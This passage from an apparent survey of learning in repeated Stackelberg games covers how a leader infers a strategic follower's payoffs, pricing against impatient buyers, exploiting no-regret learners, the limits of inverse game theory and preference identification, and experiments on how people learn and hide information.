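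This works only if she can commit to waiting. Once he has honestly played Right at p = 0.4, she knows that a is 1 and would gain about 11 by acting at once instead of waiting 29 rounds. If he expects her to do that, he will lie. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that she commits to a policy before the game starts. They also suggest that a third party could hold back the follower's actions until the delay is over, as an advertising exchange might do for its sellers. Commitment is therefore still needed when the follower is impatient, and Albert and colleagues' results depend on it too.

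### Tolerating small lies

Even with a long delay, the follower may lie when he loses almost nothing by it. At p = 0.49, for example, a follower with a = 1 loses only 0.02 by playing Left, but this lie is enough to mislead the halving search permanently.

The leader can protect herself by leaving a margin for false replies. In the example game, a false reply lowers the follower's payoff by (1 + a) times the distance between p and his threshold. If he won't accept a loss of more than ε, he can reply falsely only when p is within ε of the threshold. When he plays Left at p, she should therefore conclude only that the threshold is below p + ε. If she sets ε to a quarter of the remaining interval, each test leaves three-quarters of the interval instead of half. Narrowing the interval to a millionth of its original width then takes about 48 tests instead of 20.

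She also has to decide what to play while she waits. She could run many copies of her search in turn, so that each copy waits long enough before using an answer, but this can multiply her losses by the length of the delay. Haghtalab and colleagues usually find it better to make one test and then, while she waits, play the best strategy that earlier tests have shown to be safe. As the search narrows, the safe strategy approaches the best one, so most of her losses from waiting come early.

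The table shows how the leader's regret grows under their algorithms, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors. Regret here is her shortfall over T rounds from the Stackelberg value, or from the best fixed price when the buyer's value varies.

| Setting | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Security game with n targets | n × (log T + H) |
| Selling to a buyer whose value never changes | log T + H × log H |
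| Selling to a buyer whose value is redrawn each round | √T + H |
| General games with a finite number of actions | H × a power of log T, times a factor that depends on the number of leader actions |

In all four settings, a leader facing an impatient follower loses almost nothing per round if the game is long enough. The last result requires that none of the regions where a given reply is best is too small. Otherwise, the leader could need an exponential number of tests even against an honest follower.

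The result for security games comes from a faster search. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that among strategies that guard only gates the attacker would be willing to attack, the one that leaves him the lowest payoff is also the best for the defender. If he attacks a gate that she guards 20% of the time, his payoff from it is at least as high as any he could get under her best strategy, so that strategy must guard the gate at least 20% of the time. Each attack raises this minimum for one gate, and a lie that loses him little payoff shifts it only slightly. The number of attacks needed for a good approximation grows roughly in proportion to n, while Peng and colleagues' exact method needs on the order of n³.

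A leader who doesn't know how impatient the follower is can run several searches at once, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. A search with too short a delay may give a false answer, but those with long enough delays will still be right. If their answers conflict, she ignores the searches with the shortest delays until the rest agree. In security games this increases her regret by only about a factor of log T.

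### Selling to an impatient buyer

The work on delays builds on earlier research on pricing. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies online advertising exchanges, where the same advertiser may want to buy thousands of ad views a day and is often the only bidder. Advertisers tend to be less patient than the websites that sell the space, because someone who looked at shoes this morning may have lost interest by next week, and an ad for a film is worth little long after its release. The No Learning Theorem assumes that both sides are equally patient, so it doesn't apply here.

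A seller who simply uses a no-regret rule to set prices will do badly. Suppose the buyer values each view at 0.8 but refuses every price above 0.05. Higher prices earn nothing, so the rule settles near 0.05. The seller has almost no regret by the usual definition, because the buyer would have refused any higher price. Amin and colleagues point out that a better rule only makes this happen sooner. They therefore compare the seller's earnings with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

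Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1, lowers it by a small fraction after every refusal (about 1% in a game of 10,000 rounds) and leaves it unchanged after every purchase. A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9 benefits from refusing until the price falls to about 0.73, because each refusal gives up one round's gain in exchange for a price that is 1% lower in every later round. After that he always buys. The seller earns about 750 less than the 8,000 she would have earned by charging an honest buyer 0.8.

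In general, the seller's loss under this algorithm grows no faster than H × √T, which is 1,000 in this example, ignoring constants. Haghtalab and colleagues' bound of log T + H × log H comes to about 32.

For a buyer whose value changes from round to round, Amin and colleagues have the seller try each price for a set number of rounds, then spend the rest of the phase charging the price that earned the most. Each phase is twice as long as the one before. The trial rounds give the seller more data, and they make the buyer lose more by lying, because misleading her means refusing good offers until the trials end.

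The seller can't guarantee small losses unless the buyer is impatient. Amin and colleagues prove that whatever algorithm she uses, she loses at least H/12 against some buyer. If that buyer doesn't discount the future, H equals the number of rounds, so she loses at least 1/12 per round on average, however long they play. She can still learn his value by picking every price at random and ignoring his replies. He then has no reason to lie, so his purchases soon show what he is willing to pay. But if she planned to use this information, he would have a reason to hide it.

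### Exploiting a learning rule

A follower who uses a no-regret rule may care a lot about the future, but his rule doesn't account for how the leader will react to his play. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study how much a leader can earn against such a follower if she knows his payoffs. She can get arbitrarily close to her Stackelberg value by repeating a strategy very close to her best commitment, and she can earn more than that value against some no-regret rules.

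The following game is based on one of theirs. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. She gains only at Bottom-Right, but if she plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower's best response is Middle. If she plays Bottom exactly half the time, he plays Right, and her gains and losses cancel out.

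Suppose he always plays the action that would have earned him the most over all the rounds so far. Researchers call rules that roughly do this "mean-based". Several popular no-regret rules, including EXP3, are mean-based. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows the total that each of his actions would have earned him.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | What he plays next |
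|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

He plays Left for the first 550 rounds, which earns her nothing, and then Right for 450 rounds, which earns her 2 each time. She averages 0.9 a round instead of 0. He responds to her average play over the whole game, so he keeps playing Right long after Middle has become the better reply.

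His total payoff is 0, and no single action would have earned him more, so he has no regret. But she played Bottom whenever he played Right. Replacing Right with Middle in those rounds would have earned him 450, so his swap regret is large.

The leader can predict a mean-based follower from these running totals alone, so Deng and colleagues describe her task as steering the totals along the most profitable path. They leave open how to find that path. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' paper on local optima cites later proofs that the problem is NP-hard even when she knows the follower's payoffs.

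### Why a no-swap-regret rule prevents this

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't get more than her Stackelberg value in the long run if the follower's rule also has no swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the action he played:

1. Take all the rounds in which he played Right, and work out how often the leader played each of her actions in those rounds. This gives her average strategy against Right.
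2. If another action would have been a better reply to that average, he could have gained by replacing every use of Right with it. Since he has almost no swap regret, Right must be a best response or he must have played it very rarely.
3. Her average payoff in these rounds is therefore no higher than what she would get by committing to that average strategy and having him best respond. By definition, this is at most her Stackelberg value.
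4. The same holds for each of his other actions, so it also holds for her average over the whole game.

In the last example, the leader's average strategy over the rounds when the follower played Right was pure Bottom, and Right isn't a best response to Bottom. If the follower has only two actions, as in the example game, the limit applies to any no-regret rule. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe this limit geometrically. The long-run outcomes a leader can reach against such a rule are mixtures of outcomes in which the follower best-responds to her strategy, so she can do no better than play her Stackelberg strategy in every round.

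Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learning rule has high swap regret against some sequence of payoffs, then there is a game in which a leader can use that sequence to earn more than her Stackelberg value. The paper builds this game by giving the leader one action for each round of the sequence.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the protection may be slow to take effect. Suppose the follower has an action that is always worth 0.01 less to him than another but earns the leader 10 more. If his rule allows swap regret of 1/√T per round, he could play the worse action throughout the first 10,000 rounds. The paper also says that the follower needs a stronger rule if he has private information in each round.

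Not all of these results extend to more than one follower. Two no-regret learners who face the same leader may not settle on a Nash equilibrium between themselves, even if the leader repeats one strategy. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which she earns less than her Stackelberg value as a result. She can guarantee only a version of that value that assumes the followers reach a correlated equilibrium.

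### Learning an unknown learner's payoffs

A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs has to work them out from how his learning rule responds to her play. This is easy in the example game. Suppose a is 2 and the follower best responds to the average p so far. After 100 rounds at p = 0.5, he is playing Left, and the leader switches to always playing Down. About 50 rounds later, the average falls below 1/3 and he switches to Right. From the timing of his switch, she can tell that a is between 1.98 and 2.02.

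Larger games can be much harder. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies a leader who knows only her own payoffs and plays against a follower who uses a learning rule. To find his best response to a new strategy, she plays that strategy until it dominates the part of the history that his rule takes into account. If his regret is small over every stretch of rounds, earlier rounds soon stop affecting his choices, and the number of rounds she needs is polynomial in the number of strategies she has to test. If his regret is small only over the game as a whole, she can need exponentially many rounds.

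In the paper's hardest example, the follower has a different best reply to each of the leader's actions, along with several safe actions that do reasonably well against a mixture of the leader's actions but earn her nothing. A mean-based follower plays a safe action unless one of the leader's actions makes up a large enough share of the whole history, so the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions tested. If that share were 90%, each new test would take nine times as many rounds as everything before it, and testing ten actions would take about a billion rounds.

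The leader needs only a polynomial number of rounds in the same game against a follower who uses a no-swap-regret rule, because he can't keep playing a safe action for long after it stops being his best reply. So in this game, the rule that best protects him from a leader who knows his payoffs also reveals those payoffs fastest to a leader who doesn't. It does both because it responds quickly to changes in her play.

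*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) assumes instead that the follower doesn't see the leader's strategy, so he forecasts it and best responds to his forecast. His forecasts only have to be calibrated, meaning right on average. For example, if his forecasts put the chance of Up at 40% on average in the rounds in which he played Right, then the leader must have played Up in about 40% of those rounds.

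Such a follower has no swap regret, so the leader can't get more than her Stackelberg value in the long run. The paper proves that she can reach it without knowing his payoffs if his forecasts are calibrated over every stretch of the game. She repeats each test strategy until his forecasts are close to it, then settles on a strategy far enough from any boundary that small forecasting errors don't change his reply.

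Neither player needs to know much for this, but the guarantee is weak in games of realistic length. Part of the bound on her shortfall shrinks like 1 over the fourteenth root of T, the number of rounds. Ignoring other factors, that part is still 0.37 after a million rounds and takes 10^14 rounds to fall to 0.1. She may do much better in practice, since the bound holds for every calibrated follower.

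A mean-based follower is harder to learn from because he never forgets the leader's earlier play. In their paper on local optima, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore have the leader change her average play only in small steps, as in the search for a = 2 above. She moves towards higher payoffs until she reaches a boundary, then looks for neighbouring regions that might earn her more. After finding each one, she looks for the next only where the new region meets those she already knows, so she does not have to hit very small regions by chance. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on accuracy mentioned earlier.

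### Would a rational follower behave this way?

A follower doesn't usually choose to be impatient. An advertiser, for example, can't decide to value a view next month as much as one today. But he might be able to hand his buying to an agency that will deal with the same seller for years and cares about its results throughout. The seller would then need a longer delay.

A follower can change his learning rule more easily than his impatience. If the leader knows the game and repeats her Stackelberg strategy, a no-swap-regret rule is a sensible reply, because the follower can do no better than best respond. But if she is using his play to learn his value of a, he could earn more by imitating a follower with a higher a. A patient follower who knew what she was doing would therefore abandon the rule. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend their objection about myopic followers to learning rules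 for this reason.

The leader may also have a reason to abandon a learning rule. In the example game, two no-swap-regret rules would settle on Up-Left, which earns her less than repeating her Stackelberg strategy. Brown and colleagues show that a pair of no-swap-regret rules can be in equilibrium only if a single correlated equilibrium of the stage game gives both players their Stackelberg values. In almost all games, this requires a pure Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception because neither player gains by committing.

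The best defence of learning rules is that the follower may know too little to do better. To choose a profitable lie, he has to predict how the leader will react, which requires knowing something about her payoffs or her algorithm. A no-swap-regret rule works without that knowledge and limits his losses whatever she does. It is a reasonable choice for a bidding program that faces thousands of unfamiliar sellers, but this defence is less convincing when two parties have dealt with each other for years.

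## What observed choices can and cannot identify

A leader can remain unsure of a follower's preferences even if he best responds honestly in every round and she has as many rounds as she likes. She can use binary search or a similar method to find out how he will reply to almost anything she commits to, but some of his preferences never affect his replies, so she can't learn them by watching him.

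### Preferences that never affect a reply

Let C be the table of the follower's payoffs, with a row for each of the leader's actions and a column for each of the follower's. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy x, the follower's expected payoff from action j is x·C_j, the average of column j weighted by the leader's probabilities. The follower picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

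Now suppose we add r_i to each of the follower's payoffs in row i, where r_i depends only on the leader's action. The follower's action j is then worth x·C_j + x·r. The extra x·r is the same for all his actions, so his best response doesn't change. Multiplying all his payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change it either, because this multiplies every action's average payoff by that number.

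The table gives the payoffs of three followers in the example game. As far as their replies are concerned, all three have a = 1, and they switch from Right to Left when p rises above 0.5.

| Follower | Up-Left | Up-Right | Down-Left | Down-Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prefers Up | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Prefers Down | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

A man's habit of carrying an umbrella only on wet days shows that he dislikes getting soaked, but not whether he likes rain.

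This doesn't matter to a leader who cares only about her own payoff, because her best commitment against all three followers is p = 0.5, which earns her 3.5. It matters a lot if she wants to be generous, because she can't tell from a follower's replies whether she would be helping. Always playing Up would lower her own payoff by 1.5 a round. It would raise the second follower's payoff from 5.5 to 11 but cut the third follower's from 5.5 to 1.

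In a game with m leader actions and n follower actions, the follower has m × n payoffs. His replies can't reveal the m row amounts or the overall scale, which leaves at most m × (n − 1) − 1 numbers to learn. That is one number in a two-by-two game (*a* in the example game) and 89 out of 100 in a ten-by-ten game.

### What a costly reply can show

A follower who looks beyond the current round can reveal more, because he may accept a loss now to change what the leader does next. Suppose she commits to p = 0.25 today and to playing Up tomorrow if he replies Left today, or Down if he replies Right, and he knows this. Each of the three followers loses 0.5 today by playing Left. The neutral follower can get 1 tomorrow in either case, so he plays Right. The follower who prefers Up plays Left because it gains him 10 tomorrow. If she then makes the opposite promise, Down after Left and Up after Right,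 only the follower who prefers Down plays Left.

She can also measure how strong the preference is. If choosing Left gives the second follower only a 4% chance that she plays Up tomorrow, and she plays Down otherwise, he expects to gain 0.4 and won't give up 0.5 for it. At 6%, he expects to gain 0.6, so he will. He switches at 5%, which shows that her playing Up is worth 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 more to him than her playing Down.

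The leader has to keep her promise and not use the answer for anything else, since a follower who looks ahead could otherwise disguise his preferences. Even then, she learns only how strong his preferences are relative to one another. If fairness means giving way to whoever cares more, she would have to know whether a gain of 10 on his scale is larger or smaller than a gain of 1 on hers, which she cannot learn from his choices.

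### Actions he never chooses

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that adding row amounts and rescaling are the only changes to individual payoffs that preserve best responses in every game. In a particular game, other changes may also preserve them. Suppose the neutral follower has a third action, Centre, which is worth the same to him whatever the leader does. The better of Left and Right always gives him at least 0.5. If he never plays Centre, the leader can conclude that it is worth no more than 0.5 to him, but cannot tell whether it is worth 0.49 or −1,000.

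If he never makes mistakes, she doesn't need to know which. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which ignoring such an action is dangerous. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

Action 2 is always slightly better for the follower. If he never errs, the leader should play Bottom and earn 1.1. But if he plays action 1 by mistake more than about once in a thousand rounds, Top is better for her.

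### Learning from mistakes

Wu and colleagues point out that a follower's mistakes can show the leader how strongly he prefers one action to another. If he plays action 1 almost as often as action 2, the two are probably worth nearly the same to him. If he always best responded, the leader would learn only which action he prefers, not by how much.

To turn frequencies into payoffs, the leader needs a model of his errors. The usual one is the logit formula, also called quantal response:

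probability of action j = exp(λ × x·C_j) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × x·C_k) over all his actions k.

The number λ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. When λ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows, the agent comes closer to best responding. For any two actions, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals λ times the difference in their values.

For example, suppose λ is 4 and the leader commits to p = 0.5 in every round. Left is then worth (a − 1)/2 more to the follower than Right.

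| True a | A follower who best responds | A follower who errs, with λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Never plays Left | Plays Left 21% of the time |
| 1 | Is indifferent | Plays Left 50% of the time |
| 3 | Always plays Left | Plays Left 98% of the time |
| 9 | Always plays Left | Plays Right about once in nine million rounds |

If the follower errs, she can estimate *a* without changing p, as long as *a* isn't too large. Wu and colleagues prove that if she could see his exact probabilities, she could work out every difference between his payoffs in the same row from m different commitments, however many actions he has. She still can't learn the row amounts, because they cancel out of the logit formula, just as they do in a best response.

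In practice she sees only one action per round. The number of rounds she needs is then of the order of

m × log(mn/δ) ÷ (ρ × ε²),

where ε is the error she accepts, δ is the chance of missing that target, and ρ is the lowest probability with which he plays any action during her tests. A follower who errs will sometimes play even an action that is best only in a tiny region, so she avoids the exponentially long search that a perfect best responder can require.

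This advantage depends on ρ, which Wu and colleagues say is about 1/n for typical followers. They cite experiments on people in which λ was estimated at 7.6 or between 4 and 16, for payoffs between 0 and 1. With payoffs in that range, the best action can be up to 55 times as likely as the worst if λ is 4, about 2,000 times if it is 7.6, and nearly nine million times if it is 16. A very reliable follower may therefore be almost as hard to learn from as a perfect one. When one reply is much more frequent than the others, Wu and colleagues have the leader switch to a different mixture, which brings the frequencies closer together unless λ is very high. Their tests use only artificial followers because they could not get data on real ones.

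The formula also makes strong assumptions about the errors. It describes a follower who misjudges the value of each action by a random amount and then picks whichever seems best. These errors must be independent of one another, have the same spread for every action and follow a Gumbel distribution. If the follower plays Left out of habit, the leader will mistake the habit for a preference.

She also has to know λ. At p = 0.5, a follower with a = 1.5 and λ = 4 plays Left 73% of the time, and so does one with a = 3 and λ = 1. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) show in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that this problem is general in the zero-sum games they study. Unless something else fixes the scale of the payoffs, an observer who doesn't know λ can't tell careful players with little at stake from careless players with a lot at stake. She can learn only the ratio of the payoffs to the noise. If she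 assumes the wrong scale, she still gets the payoffs' relative sizes right.

In the example game, Down-Right is worth 1 more than Down-Left, which fixes the scale. The leader can therefore estimate λ from the follower's replies to Down and λ × a from his replies to Up, then divide the second estimate by the first to get a.

### Preferences or irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if she knows nothing about how he errs, his behaviour is compatible with any preferences at all. They are writing about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer. They describe a person by a set of preferences and a "planner", the rule that turns those preferences into behaviour. Applied to the neutral follower, their argument gives at least four explanations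 of what he does.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| The payoffs in the first table | Picks the action worth the most to him |
| The same payoffs with their signs reversed | Picks the action worth the least to him |
| Nothing, so every payoff is 0 | Plays Left if p is above 0.5 and Right if it is below |
| To play Left if p is above 0.5 and Right if it is below | Picks the action worth the most to him |

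All four predict the same reply to every p, so further tests can't distinguish them. The differences matter to anyone who wants to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whatever a helper does will, under some preferences, fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the preferences and the planner. Running such a program for the correct explanation produces the person's behaviour, and a few more lines can relabel that behaviour as a fixed rule followed by someone who wants nothing. This empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the correct one. Reversing the preferences and having the planner reverse them back also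 adds only a few lines.

They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify every human bias in detail, including, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the biases also shape the behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour has to include their effects. The sensible explanation could therefore be very long and still be the shortest available. But this objection doesn't help rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as short as the sensible one whichever of them is correct.

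In practice, the leader may not need to know which of the four explanations is right. Her best commitment is the same under all four, so she can earn her Stackelberg value anyway. She needs to know only if she wants to help the follower or predict what he would do in a different game.

Another reply is that a mild assumption rules out the strangest cases. If people choose what is better for them more often than what is worse, the follower can't have the reversed preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some such assumption is needed, and they note that people often agree when judging one another's motives and so must already share such assumptions. But they argue that nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone.

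The logit formula is one such assumption, but it has been criticized as too strong because human errors are often systematic. Suppose a follower with a = 1 always thinks that p is 0.1 higher than it is. He switches to Left at p = 0.4, exactly as an unbiased follower with a = 1.5 would. If the leader assumes the follower is unbiased, more rounds of the same game only make the leader more confident that a = 1.5.

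### Choices that depend on beliefs

The biased follower misjudges a strategy that he can see. When the players move simultaneously, the follower has to guess the leader's strategy. Suppose a follower with a = 1/3 thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader will play Up. Left is worth 0.27 to him and Right 0.2, so he plays Left. Another follower, with a = 3, thinks the chance is only 20%. Left is worth 0.6 to him and Right 0.8, so he plays Right. An observer who ignored their beliefs would conclude that the first follower likes Up-Left more, when the second does.

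Inverse game theory, which infers players' payoffs from their behaviour, usually deals with this problem by assuming that the players are in equilibrium. Each player's beliefs about the others are then correct, so the observer can infer those beliefs from what the others do.

In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) look for payoffs consistent with the observed frequency of each combination of actions in a correlated equilibrium. Under those payoffs, no player could have gained on average by switching from any action he uses to any alternative. These conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown payoffs, so a computer can quickly find payoffs that satisfy all of them if the structure of the game, such as whose actions affect whom, is known. Finding the structure as well is NP-hard.

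Finding payoffs that fit the observed choices is much easier than finding the players' actual payoffs. If the players in the example game always play Up-Left, any positive a fits, and the follower's payoffs when the leader plays Down could be anything. Payoffs of zero everywhere also fit every equilibrium of every game, so Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude them by requiring the payoffs to add up to 1. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) measures how much the data leave open by computing how far apart two games can be when both fit the same data.

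### Equations and inequalities

An observer learns more from an equilibrium when players randomise. A player who randomises between two actions must value them equally, so the observer gets an equation instead of an inequality. This is why the leader in the earlier example of two bidding programs could work out the value of *a* from how often her own program played Up.

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) study how many rounds an observer needs to find all the payoffs that fit an equilibrium. She can't always tell whether two actions must be worth the same to a player. After he has chosen Left a thousand times in a row, he may still play Right once in a million rounds, which would mean the two are worth exactly the same to him. If he never plays Right, it follows only that Left is worth at least as much. Barbara and colleagues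 prove that no fixed number of rounds is enough to tell these cases apart in every game.

The observer can find the set if she knows that players use each action either never or at least, say, 1% of the time. About 300 rounds without Right would then make her 95% sure that it is never played. She also needs to estimate the frequencies accurately, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Barbara and colleagues also consider players who are only approximately in equilibrium. In that case, the observer can find the set without assuming a minimum frequency, but she needs more rounds the closer the players are to an exact equilibrium.

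Even an observer who knows the choice frequencies exactly gets few equations for the payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study zero-sum games in which both players err according to the logit formula with a known λ. If the players have m and n actions, the equilibrium gives m + n − 2 equations for m × n payoffs. These equations determine the payoffs only if the observer already knows that the payoffs depend on at most m + n − 2 underlying numbers and the equations she uses are independent. The table compares the number of equations in different settings when each player has ten actions.

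| What the observer sees | What she learns about the payoffs |
|---|---|
| A follower who errs, with known λ, answering ten suitably different commitments | 90 equations for his 100 payoffs |
| An equilibrium of a zero-sum game with errors and known λ | 18 equations for the 100 payoffs that define the game |
| An exact equilibrium in which both players use every action | 9 equations for each player's 100 payoffs |
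| An exact equilibrium in which each player uses one action | 9 inequalities for each player's 100 payoffs |

The leader in the first row learns the most because she can vary her strategy and the follower sees each change. In equilibrium, each player faces the same strategy in every round, so an observer never learns how that player would respond to a different strategy.

Changes from outside the interaction can overcome some of these limits. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest watching the same drivers on days when different roads are closed, and *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) fits payoffs to approximate equilibria observed under varying outside conditions. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), an observer learns the payoffs of players who use no-regret rules, but does so by adding payments and sending signals, which go beyond interaction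 alone.

A player who wants more equations could change her own strategy instead, but then she may no longer know what the other player expects. Suppose she plays Up half the time after a period of playing it more often, and the other player, who has a = 1 and λ = 4, still thinks the chance of Up is 60%. He plays Left 69% of the time. If she assumes he knows the chance is now 50%, she will conclude that a is 1.4. His beliefs are most likely to be accurate after she has played steadily for a long time, but steady play gives her the fewest equations.

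## What people do when they do not know each other's payoffs

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to check what one party has learnt about another's preferences. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and pays them in money, so she knows the subjects' preferences if they care only about their own earnings. A subject who dislikes earning more than his partner, for example, has preferences that differ from the payoffs she set.

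### Guessing the other player's payoffs

The most direct way to test whether people learn each other's payoffs is to ask them. In *Can You Guess the Game You're Playing?*, Oechssler and Schipper (2000) had subjects play a two-by-two game repeatedly, asked them to guess the structure of their opponent's payoffs, and rewarded correct answers. They wanted to know whether subjects learn the features that matter, such as which reply is best against each action, and whether they play an equilibrium regardless of what they have learnt.

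Asking about best replies is fairer than asking for exact payoffs, since choices can't fully reveal payoffs. But it also makes guessing easier. Leaving ties aside, the follower in a two-by-two game can have only four patterns of best replies: always Left, always Right, Left against Up and Right against Down, or the reverse. So a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

Players may not learn much more once play has settled down. If a myopic pair ends up at Up-Left, the leader never sees a reply to Down, so two of the four patterns remain possible. In the example game, she could find out by playing Down long enough for the follower to react, though this would at first lower her payoff from 2 to 1. A prize for guessing correctly gives her an extra reason to try, so subjects who expect one may learn more about each other than players who only want to do well in the game.

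### Equilibrium without full information

Cox, Shachat and Walker (2001), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Bayesian Learning of Nash Equilibrium Play*, tested Jordan's model, in which Bayesian players who know only their own payoffs come to expect equilibrium play. They used an example in which the model makes a unique prediction in nearly every round. When the subjects' true payoffs gave the game a single pure equilibrium, play converged to it, even when subjects had not learnt everything about one another. When the game had two pure equilibria, subjects did not behave as the model predicts.

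The first result supports the view that players can reach equilibrium without identifying each other's preferences, but it is weak evidence that they use Bayesian reasoning to do so. Much simpler rules, such as Hart and Mas-Colell's rule with two rounds of memory, also lead to a single pure equilibrium. The second result doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn preferences, because two friends who know each other's tastes perfectly can still go to different cafés if both would suit them. Jordan's players avoid this problem because they start with a shared prior and already play an equilibrium given their beliefs. Strangers in a laboratory may not do either.

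In a follow-up, *Unobserved heterogeneity and equilibrium*, Shachat and Walker (2004) studied how individual subjects reason. They found that subjects differed clearly but used only a few easily described decision rules. The game had one pure-strategy equilibrium and many mixed-strategy equilibria. The data fitted only one of these, a mixed equilibrium consistent with Jordan's model. One possible explanation is that a player who doesn't know which rule her opponent follows faces much the same uncertainty as if he were randomising. Subjects as a group could then behave as the Bayesian model predicts even if few of them reasoned in a Bayesian way.

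### Preferences or habits?

A subject who predicts her opponent well may have worked out what he wants or may only have noticed what he tends to do. Economists try to tell which by fitting learning models to subjects' choices.

In *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games*, Feltovich (2000) compared two kinds of learning model. A reinforcement learner repeats actions that have earned high payoffs, without forming beliefs about the opponent. A belief-based learner predicts the opponent's next action from past ones and responds to that prediction. Neither learner needs to know the opponent's payoffs. In Feltovich's games, which had several stages and gave the players different information, both models predict that play will circle around the Nash equilibrium much more than it moves towards it, and the subjects' play fitted this pattern.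 Both models described the subjects' play better than Nash equilibrium did by almost every measure, but which model did better depended on the measure.

Chen and Khoroshilov (2003) studied people who knew even less, using earlier data from cost-sharing and coordination games played under "extremely limited information". They compared three models that use only payoffs. The best model for the coordination games and one of the two cost-sharing schemes was one in which a player keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and learns nothing about anyone else. None of the three fitted the other scheme well.

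An observer can often describe how people play without assuming that they infer each other's payoffs. This doesn't prove that they never do, because a subject who had worked out her opponent's payoffs might make the same choices as one who was only tracking his habits.

Some subjects do more than repeat actions that earned them high payoffs. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 32 pairs play a competitive game in which each player had two actions. In equilibrium, both players would earn the same. But the first player's highest payoff comes from the action he should choose more often, while the second player's comes from the action she should choose less often. Most second players chose that action too often, and only 15% of all second players scored more than their opponent.

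Most of these subjects were best described by a model in which a player forecasts the opponent's choices and allows for how her own actions will change them. Simple reinforcement was the best fit for fewer than 10%. Other subjects, who played against learning algorithms, showed a similar range of sophistication. These people were learning how an opponent reacts, which is useful to a leader who wants to steer him. The experiment did not test whether anyone could use this knowledge of his behaviour to work out what he wanted.

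### Do people hide what they know?

Aumann and Maschler's theory predicts when an informed player should conceal his information in a zero-sum game. Jacquemet and Koessler tested this prediction with 158 people in Strasbourg in *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (2011). Each pair played 20 games together, four of each length from one to five rounds. At the start of each game, a random draw chose one of two payoff tables, and in most sessions one player learnt which one. Both players saw each other's actions after every round, but the uninformed player learnt the true table and her earnings only when the game ended.

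In the main version, 33 pairs played the coin-tossing example from the section on hiding. The prize was 10 points, which went to the uninformed player whenever the informed player didn't win it. The informed player uses his information when he plays the action that can win in the true payoff table. The table of results shows how often he did this in the first round and what he earned per round over the whole game. The last column shows what he would have averaged if he had always used his information and his opponent had drawn the right conclusion from his first move.

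| Rounds in the game | Best first-round rate of use | Observed first-round rate | Best average payoff | Observed average payoff | Payoff from always using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 5.00 | 4.62 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 89% | 3.75 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 79% | 3.33 | 3.53 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 57% | 73% | 3.21 | 3.09 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 58% | 3.07 | 2.65 | 1.00 |

The subjects understood the basic trade-off between using their information and hiding it. They hid it more at the start of longer games, when revealing it would hurt them for more rounds, but they still hid it too little. In the middle three rounds of a five-round game, the best strategy was to use the information 57% of the time on average. The subjects used it 71%, 74% and 85% of the time. In the last round, when they no longer had a reason to hide it, they used it 98% of the time.

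Informed players lost the most from hiding too little of their information in two-round games, where they could have guaranteed themselves an average payoff of 3.75 by using it only in the last round. Jacquemet and Koessler report that Feltovich had already found the same overuse of information, and unexpectedly low payoffs for informed subjects, in a two-round version of the game.

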